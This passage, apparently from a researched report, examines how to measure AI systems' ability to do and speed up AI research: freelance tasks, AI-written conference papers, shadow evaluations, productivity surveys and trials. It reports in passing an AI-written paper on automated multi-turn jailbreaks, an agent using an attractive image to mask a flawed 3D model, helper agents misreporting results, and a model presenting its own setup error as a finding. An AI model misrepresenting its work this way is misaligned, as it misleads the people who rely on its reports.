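Replacing the program with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the human judges accepted GPT-5.5's work on 6.3% of the projects and Claude Opus 4.8's on 8.3%. An AI judge's acceptance rates were almost three times as high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times as high for Opus 4.8. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of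 a building whose 3D model was flawed. A judge could only discover this by opening the model. The AI judge ranked the agents correctly, so it could help to compare two agents but not to decide whether either is good enough.

### Papers under blind review

Some teams have tested AI on open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to scientific conferences. The best-known case is the AI Scientist, developed by the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities and described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The system proposes ideas, discards those too similar to published work, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it.

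The team submitted three of the AI's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two did not reach it. The team withdrew the highest-scoring paper, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise.

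This workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. Three typical workshop submissions would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. Even if each of the AI Scientist's papers were half as likely to be accepted as a typical one, the chance would have been about 73%. People also picked out the most promising ideas and drafts at each stage. Lu and colleagues say this only saved money, because the same papers would have appeared anyway among many others. They would have, but someone would still have had to find the good ones. The team's own researchers judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

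Zochi, a system from the company Intology, did better on this measure. In 2025, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted Zochi's paper for the main proceedings. The paper presents an automated way to get chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it before submission and helped answer the conference's reviewers.

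Acceptance is a noisy signal even for papers written by people. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If each committee accepted 25 out of 100 papers, both would accept only 12 or 13 of the same ones, and a paper that the first committee rejected would have a 17% chance of being accepted by the second. Someone who submitted ten such papers would have an 84% chance of getting at least one accepted.

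Unreported failures are a particular problem here because AI-written papers are cheap to produce. Lu and colleagues avoided this by reporting all three results and submitting nowhere else.

They also built an AI reviewer, whose balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66% on papers from 2025. Human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment had the same balanced accuracy but made the opposite mistakes.

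| | Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | Rejects a paper that the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% |
| AI reviewer | 52% | 17% |

Acceptance by the human reviewers therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.48 / 0.17, or about 2.8, as evidence that a paper meets the conference's standard. For the AI reviewer, the ratio is only 0.83 / 0.52, or about 1.6. Lu and colleagues used the AI reviewer to show that the AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models. This result is believable, since a lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, but it doesn't show how close the papers are to meeting the conference's standard.

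### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a test with open-ended questions and expert graders. Their group overlaps with the one that had an agent publish an iPhone app. In August 2026 they published the results of two "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, so it can't find the answer online. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, then grade the agent's version as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

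The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model credit, additional credit for renting processors, and web access. Each could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

| | Paper on personality | Paper on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Can researchers measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights? | Can a detector warn when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data? |
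| Overall score | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Model credit used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the original paper | 52 | 69 |

The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, used hundreds of hours of processor time and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle. Both sets of authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested the authors.

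The research went wrong after that. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the agents' logs:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They rejected promising ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data, and presented the negative results as important findings.
2. They didn't respond creatively to criticism. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and they mostly reacted by adding caveats and claiming less.
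3. They didn't start again when an approach had failed. The agent working on tables ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, it stuck to the conclusion that no such detector could work.
4. They managed their time and money badly. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, soon after its reviewer had rejected it again.
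5. They lost track of instructions. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected most strongly to its main conclusion. The agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that none of them worked, and inferred that no signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to make a paper look better. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

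The AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the experts, including the hand-picked data. However, they also listed many trivial problems, and the agents gave them all similar weight. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, a company could use their judgements to train better researchers, and progress could be quick. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well on them. In Lu and colleagues' 2025 data, always rejecting would have matched the conference's decision for 56% of papers, not far below the AI reviewer's 63%.

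Before the experiments, twelve collaborators had predicted how the agents would do.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the paper earn at least a weak accept? | 30% (median) | No |
| Will the agents produce findings of some interest to the authors? | 60% (median) | Yes |
| Will they take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Will they get stuck in errors they can't fix? | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
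| Will they cherry-pick their results? | 7 of 11 said yes | No sign of it |

The collaborators were right to doubt the agents' research judgement, but they badly underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Someone who expected the agents to fail because of software problems would have correctly predicted the rejections but misidentified their cause, and might have predicted that better tools would fix everything.

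### What two failures prove

Two rejections are a small sample. An agent that writes an acceptable paper half the time has a 25% chance of failing twice in a row, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time has an 81% chance. Two failures therefore favour the weaker agent by a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the weaker one rises to about 76%. Two straight failures would be less than 5% likely only if the success rate were above about 78%.

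The two rejections are also consistent with the forecast of 30%. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of acceptance, both would be rejected 49% of the time. Ten rejections out of ten would be much stronger evidence against the forecast, because that would happen less than 3% of the time.

It is also unclear how well people would do under the same conditions. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of its submissions, so two typical human papers would both be rejected about 56% of the time. The original authors spent months on their papers, and nobody gave a skilled researcher the same question and six days to answer it. The results therefore show that the agents fell short of a high standard, but not that they did worse than a person would have in the same time.

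The scores and the logs are more informative than the two rejections. An agent that nearly reached the standard would probably have received at least one borderline score, but these agents got a 1 and a 2 from graders who were confident in their judgement. In the logs, the agents had money and time left and a list of the main weaknesses, yet they didn't change course, which is hard to attribute to an unlucky experiment.

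### Were the agents given a fair chance?

A better scaffold might have produced better research. Two thirds of the collaborators said beforehand that scaffold limitations might explain a failure. The bug in OpenClaw did force the agents to restart and lose some of their context, 14 times for the agent working on tables and 5 times for the other. Kirgis and colleagues reply that both agents failed in the same ways despite this difference. They had also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold after the trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

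To test the objection further, they repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found data that had changed in the real world, which was a clear improvement, but it again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining, and had little money for writing the paper.

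The second run makes it less likely that one faulty scaffold caused the failures. But Kirgis and colleagues spent less time refining this set-up and tested it on only one question. A reader of the group's summary of the study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argued that managing a budget and deciding when to stop may depend more on the scaffold than on the model. The group agreed that such tests measure the scaffold and the model together. This matters for forecasts because a company can rewrite a scaffold in weeks, while nobody knows how long it takes to train better research judgement into a model.

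The graders were not neutral either. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Several were also co-authors of the study, and the core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases and published the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others could check their judgement. The AI reviewer, which had no stake in the outcome, also mostly recommended rejection, but its usual verdict of "weak reject" was milder than the experts' scores. Bias could therefore explain part of the experts' harshness, even if it doesn't explain the rejections.

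The choice of model may be the biggest limitation. Anthropic had deliberately restricted Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the group couldn't test the company's strongest model. More reasoning had already made a difference, since in trial runs with less of it, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and handed in unreadable papers within a few days. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the tests with more papers, better scaffolds and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Both companies have since released stronger models, and AI is improving quickly at this task, so a failure from the summer of 2026 may no longer reflect what current models can do.

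Even a reliable result wouldn't show how much this kind of research matters. The group thinks that agents will make rapid progress on verifiable goals, such as making existing systems cheaper to run, but that this won't lead to explosive progress on its own. People who expect an explosion could accept every finding of the study but reject that conclusion, arguing that a company can define enough good measures to improve its models a long way. The shadow evaluations also don't test Paleka's point about agents that fail alone but speed up a team.

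### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests AI models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning a research project, running a pilot experiment or designing a chart, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. The October round had six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

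Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have sent back every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The agents in the shadow evaluations made a similar mistake, treating the results of weak experiments as discoveries.

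In November Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be unreliable graders of their own research.

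A model can average 82% without completing any task because a task can have many requirements. Suppose each task has ten and a model meets each one independently.

| Requirements met on average | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |

Real requirements aren't independent, and the hardest ones may improve last. But the example shows how a model could improve steadily for a long time without completing any task, then complete many within a few months. Someone who counts only finished tasks would see no progress until shortly before the work was automated.

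Epoch's choice of tasks also makes complete failure more likely. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers keep dropping tasks that AI has learned to do, the models will keep failing all the remaining tasks, however much of the job they automate.

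## How much faster does AI make the people who build AI?

Epoch AI now makes some of its charts with AI, although no model in its November test did any task to an employee's standard. Tests of what AI can do alone therefore miss part of its effect on research. To estimate uplift, the increase in what people produce when they work with AI, outsiders depend mostly on figures from the AI companies. Anthropic, for example, says its engineers merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2024. Their research output has probably grown much less, perhaps to between 1.5 and 3 times its 2024 level, but nobody has measured it directly.

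### Claude's share of the code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May. The share was a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much more people produce. If engineers write as much as before and Claude adds nine times as much, Claude's share is 90% and there is ten times as much code. If engineers instead hand over nine tenths of their old coding to Claude and nothing else changes, the share is also 90% but the total stays the same. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI lets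 people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort.

The eightfold increase is in total output, measured as lines of code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic compares it with 2024 in one place and with 2021 to 2025 in another. The 2024 baseline makes more sense, since output per engineer was flat until the end of that year and then began to rise. The company says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, but also that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

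Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that the average covers everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If many salespeople contributed a little code, they would lower the average and hide part of the engineers' increase. This may have happened to some extent, since non-technical employees went from two coding sessions a month with agents in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

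The measured increase in output also depends on the unit. Lines of code per person grew about 3.2 times between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but commits per engineer grew 5.1 times between December and May. A commit is a saved set of changes, and an engineer can divide the same work into a few large commits or many small ones.

The largest number Anthropic published in June was a 52-fold speed-up on a test in which Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that this isn't a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is. The test shows that Claude has become far better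 at a verifiable task, but it doesn't measure how much more the people who work with it get done.

### Claude's judgement and the work it leads

To compare Claude's research judgement with people's, Anthropic went through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher took an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

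These were all moments when the human's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic adds in a footnote that at 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Claude wins 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones, it would win most of the time overall only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions were weak. The judge also knew how the human's choice had turned out, while nobody had tried Claude's. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models faced the same moments. Even so, 13 points is only about twice the random variation expected with so few cases.

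Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed in September with a broader measure. It used a scale from Epoch AI, on which Claude leads a piece of work if people give it only high-level supervision. Claude led 1% of the company's AI research and development in March and 26% in August, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

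This large change in five months could have come about in two very different ways. Suppose that every task counts equally, and that in March people led 99 tasks and Claude led one. Claude's share would reach 26% if it took over 25 of the people's tasks, or if people still led all 99 and Claude led 34 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. In the first case people have time for something else, while in the second they gain only the value of the extra tasks.

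When Anthropic surveyed 132 employees in August 2025, they said that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done without it. This included exploratory work and what the company calls nice-to-have tools, such as interactive dashboards.

### Agent hours and spending

Both companies also count how long their agents work. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that Anthropic employees direct interactively worked six hours for every employee hour in August. Financial Express reports that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the company's research organisations.

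An agent hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains how Anthropic calculates its ratio of agent hours to human hours. The company assumes a 40-hour week for each person and adds up the running time of every agent and helper agent, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. If a researcher has six agents work on the same bug for four hours each and keeps only the best fix, that counts as 24 agent hours. Agents that took longer to do the same work would raise the ratio further.

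Agents also produce more than people can read. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Diario TI reports that in interactive sessions, agents spend about 80% of the time waiting for new instructions. More agents would therefore help only if people could direct them with less attention. Employees have started building tools to monitor their agents.

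How long agents run depends partly on users' habits. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic found that this growth was smooth across model releases and suggested that users' increasing trust may be one reason for it.

OpenAI's spending on agents jumped. By mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. At those rates, they would use more than $150,000 and $1.75 million worth over 250 working days. Willison (2026), a software developer, reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost nothing in February, about $150 in June and a steep climb from late July. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

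These amounts are what an outside customer would pay, not what the AI costs OpenAI. If the new model has a higher price, spending rises even when the amount of work stays the same. Still, OpenAI could sell this computing power or use it for experiments, so letting researchers use so much of it is some evidence that the agents are worth it.

A less striking observation from OpenAI may be better evidence of time saved. Researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved to another channel run by people. One team has stopped holding its help sessions. Employees had no obvious reason to make the number of posts look good, and each question an agent answers saves time for at least two people. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments each in August, but this is harder to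 credit to agents because the researchers also had much more computing power.

### From more code to finished work

Code has to pass review and testing before anyone can use it, and some never does. Two 2026 studies of programmers outside the leading AI companies give an idea of how much difference this makes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the firm later reversed about the same share of them as before, or less. This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply broken. But developers who have to meet a target can split their work into smaller changes or take on easier jobs, and a firm has no need to reverse a change just because it is unimportant.

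*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The increase in releases was about a sixth of the largest increase in activity. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a 700% increase in code would mean about 117% more finished work, or slightly more than twice as much as before. Anthropic's engineers do very different work, so this is only a rough comparison.

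According to Anthropic figures reported by Financial Express, commits per engineer rose 5.1 times, while deals per salesperson rose 1.7 times and hires per recruiter 1.4 times. An engineer with an AI agent can produce more commits almost at will, but deals and hires also depend on customers and candidates. The company's growth also affects these figures, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

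### From finished work to research

Researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to each other, so even eight times as much useful code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa estimates the difference with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time spent on coding before AI. If β is 50% and code output increases eightfold while other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

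This is more than the factor of 2 that Amdahl's law allows, because the law assumes a fixed mix of coding and other work. With a fixed mix, researchers would never write more than twice as much code as before, because they would run out of time for the other work that goes with it. The eightfold increase in code therefore means that extra code can partly replace other work, or that much of the extra code has little value.

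Kwa first assumes that all the code is equally valuable, and varies how easily code can replace other work.

| Can extra code replace other work? | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately well | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is barely affected by how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend the time they save on other things, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. If code is a good replacement, they spend more of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough. Anthropic could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing how its researchers divide their time. However, the uplift depends heavily on β, which Kwa sets at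 50% because that is roughly the median value that people he asks find reasonable. At 30% the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

Kwa then suggests that the true uplift might be lower because AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of Anthropic's increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code.

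People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used it to draw diagrams of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Researchers may also spend too much time on coding because it has become more fun.

The following example puts these reductions together. It uses Kwa's figures except in the third row, where the numbers are invented.

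| What increases | Assumption | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Anthropic's figure | 8 times |
| What the code does | AI's code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times |
| Value of the code | Half of it is worth a tenth as much as the rest | 2.4 times |
| Research output | Coding was half the job, and AI helps with nothing else | 1.6 times |
| Overall pace of research | Computing power matters almost as much as labour and stays the same | 1.3 times |

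This calculation is deliberately pessimistic. If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's job 1.3 times faster, research output rises by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is 2.5, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Someone who thinks 8 is far too high could therefore reasonably believe the uplift is 1.6 or 2.5, and choosing between them would require better data on the value of the code.

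The last row is the most disputed. It uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Kwa, in which researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at around 5 times, while Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. In August 2026 the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

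### Asking the staff

Another way to measure the speedup, besides counting code, is to ask researchers how much more they get done. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In the August 2025 survey, employees had reported a 50% gain. Anthropic finds the newer estimate plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

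Survey estimates of how much AI speeds up work can depend heavily on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. When METR asked how much faster AI made their work, the median answer was 3 times. METR also asked in three ways how much more value they produced with AI, for example by asking how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers to these questions were between 1.4 and 2.

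AI can speed up a researcher's tasks by more than it increases the value of her work. Suppose she works 40 hours in a week with AI. In 30 of them, she does important work that would have taken 60 hours without it. In the other 10, she builds a dashboard that would also have taken 60 hours without AI, but is only as useful as 10 unaided hours of her important work. She completes 120 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours, so she is 3 times as fast. But the value of what she produces equals that of 70 unaided hours of important work, which is an uplift of 1.75.

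Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on even without AI. METR suspects that Anthropic's survey respondents may still think of the tasks they actually did, including those they took on because AI made them easier.

METR found several reasons to doubt the high answers in its survey. Seven people claimed a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know how badly people have misjudged such gains before, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample also wasn't representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

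The figures are still useful for tracking a trend. The same people estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 a year later, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR wants to survey them again, which would show whether the increase they report matches their forecast. It recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than individual employees.

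### Taking the AI away

A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. In METR's version, software developers list the tasks they plan to do and record how long each one takes. A random draw determines whether they may use AI for each task. Without the draw, developers would use AI mainly where it helps most, so the tasks done with AI wouldn't be comparable to those done without it.

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers who worked on their own open-source projects. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, but they believed AI had cut the time by about 20%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.8). The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date. The gap between belief and measurement matters more, because people still use such beliefs as evidence. If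 Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. Their error could well be smaller, because they have much more experience with AI than those developers had.

A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the results and warned readers not to trust them.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
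|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, the second trial shows that the ten returning developers had become about 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. Both of the trial's intervals include the possibility of no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than measured. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2.

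A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts 80 of them to 9 hours and the other 20 to 1 hour, which saves 26% of the total time. If the developer keeps those 20 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. This bias grows as AI improves, because developers leave out more tasks that have become too tedious to do by hand.

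Agents have also made it harder to record time. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, and it isn't obvious which task that time should count toward. Some developers said the quality of their work depended on whether they could use AI, and some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

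METR is considering several other designs. It could give everyone the same tasks, which would stop people from withholding tasks, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. It could randomly assign developers to use AI for everything or not at all, but then even more people might refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay would probably persuade more people to join, but they couldn't show what happens over a long research project.

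Researchers have also tried to measure uplift without taking AI away from anyone. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimated that AI made them about 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for. The researcher who did the analysis treats this as a loose upper limit on uplift and thinks the true gain is substantially lower. The staff had chosen to use AI for these tasks and probably wouldn't have done all of them by hand.

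Anthropic's own employment study compared 192 of its engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't during the same period. The adopters' output rose sharply after they started. Wilmers and colleagues concede that the engineers chose when to adopt the agents, and Diario TI notes that those with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to adopt them. If an engineer starts using an agent just as a big project begins, the extra code may come partly from the project. The study found no difference in how often people later corrected or deleted human and AI code, which makes a large drop in quality less likely.

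### When the companies measure themselves

Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June figures while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Anthropic has an interest in presenting its technology to users and investors as revolutionary. OpenAI has reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay on how businesses can do more, and spend more, as its models improve.

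But the companies don't always benefit from reporting large numbers. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the overall pace of progress as a threshold, so the company has a reason to report a high uplift to investors and a low acceleration in its risk assessments. Its claim that doubling progress would take ten times the present uplift makes the threshold look far away. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey behind it provided little evidence because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions.

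The companies' least flattering statements are therefore often the most believable. Anthropic had no commercial reason to reveal that its models rarely beat a researcher's strong decisions, and OpenAI had none to reveal that people had to step in during more than half of its agents' longer successful tasks.

Ignoring the companies' figures isn't a good alternative, because only they can see the session logs, the unreleased models and how their researchers spend their time. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release. Even without a legal duty to report more, which some people propose, companies could make their figures much easier to check:

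- They could fix the definitions and the baseline in advance, and publish the totals behind each ratio. Outsiders would then know whether Claude's share of the work rose because it took over old tasks or because it did new ones.
- They could report how researchers divide their time between coding and other work, which would test Kwa's calculation.
- They could let outside experts grade a random sample of code changes for usefulness, without telling them which ones AI wrote.
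- They could all use the same survey questions. METR also suggests taking AI away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month, after asking what they would accept to give it up.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. This share should rise if companies replace researchers with computing power, but it would also rise if experiments became more expensive.

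Someone outside the company has to be able to see the underlying data. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk teams have. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that other developers could calculate the same index and have third parties validate it.

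When a new model is ready for internal use, a company could also give it to a random half of its research teams a month before the others, then compare how many of each half's experiments later led to improvements in a released model. Staff would find this trial easier to accept because nobody would have to work without AI. It would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but such gains multiply. Four new models that each raised output by 20% would together roughly double it.

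## Has AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

If AI makes researchers more productive, better models should arrive sooner. On most broad measures, the best models have improved faster since 2024, and Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 2024 speed-up came before AI agents could do much research, so something else must have caused most of it. People still disagree about what caused Anthropic's speed-up.

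### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which appeared in April, tested for a speed-up on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model;
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index of mathematics tests;
- an index of results on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning problems.

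Such an index can compare models that never took the same test, because other models took several of the tests and their results show how hard each one is. In the mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1 and the model's ability is 2 units above the difficulty, it answers correctly 88% of the time. Epoch AI then converts ability to a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

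The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest). Another candidate was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so the researchers compared how well the curves predicted data not used in the fitting. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured its error over the following six months. Then they added the next score and repeated the test.

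On three of the four measures, they found strong evidence of a speed-up. The pair of straight lines predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. That may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models much for those conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

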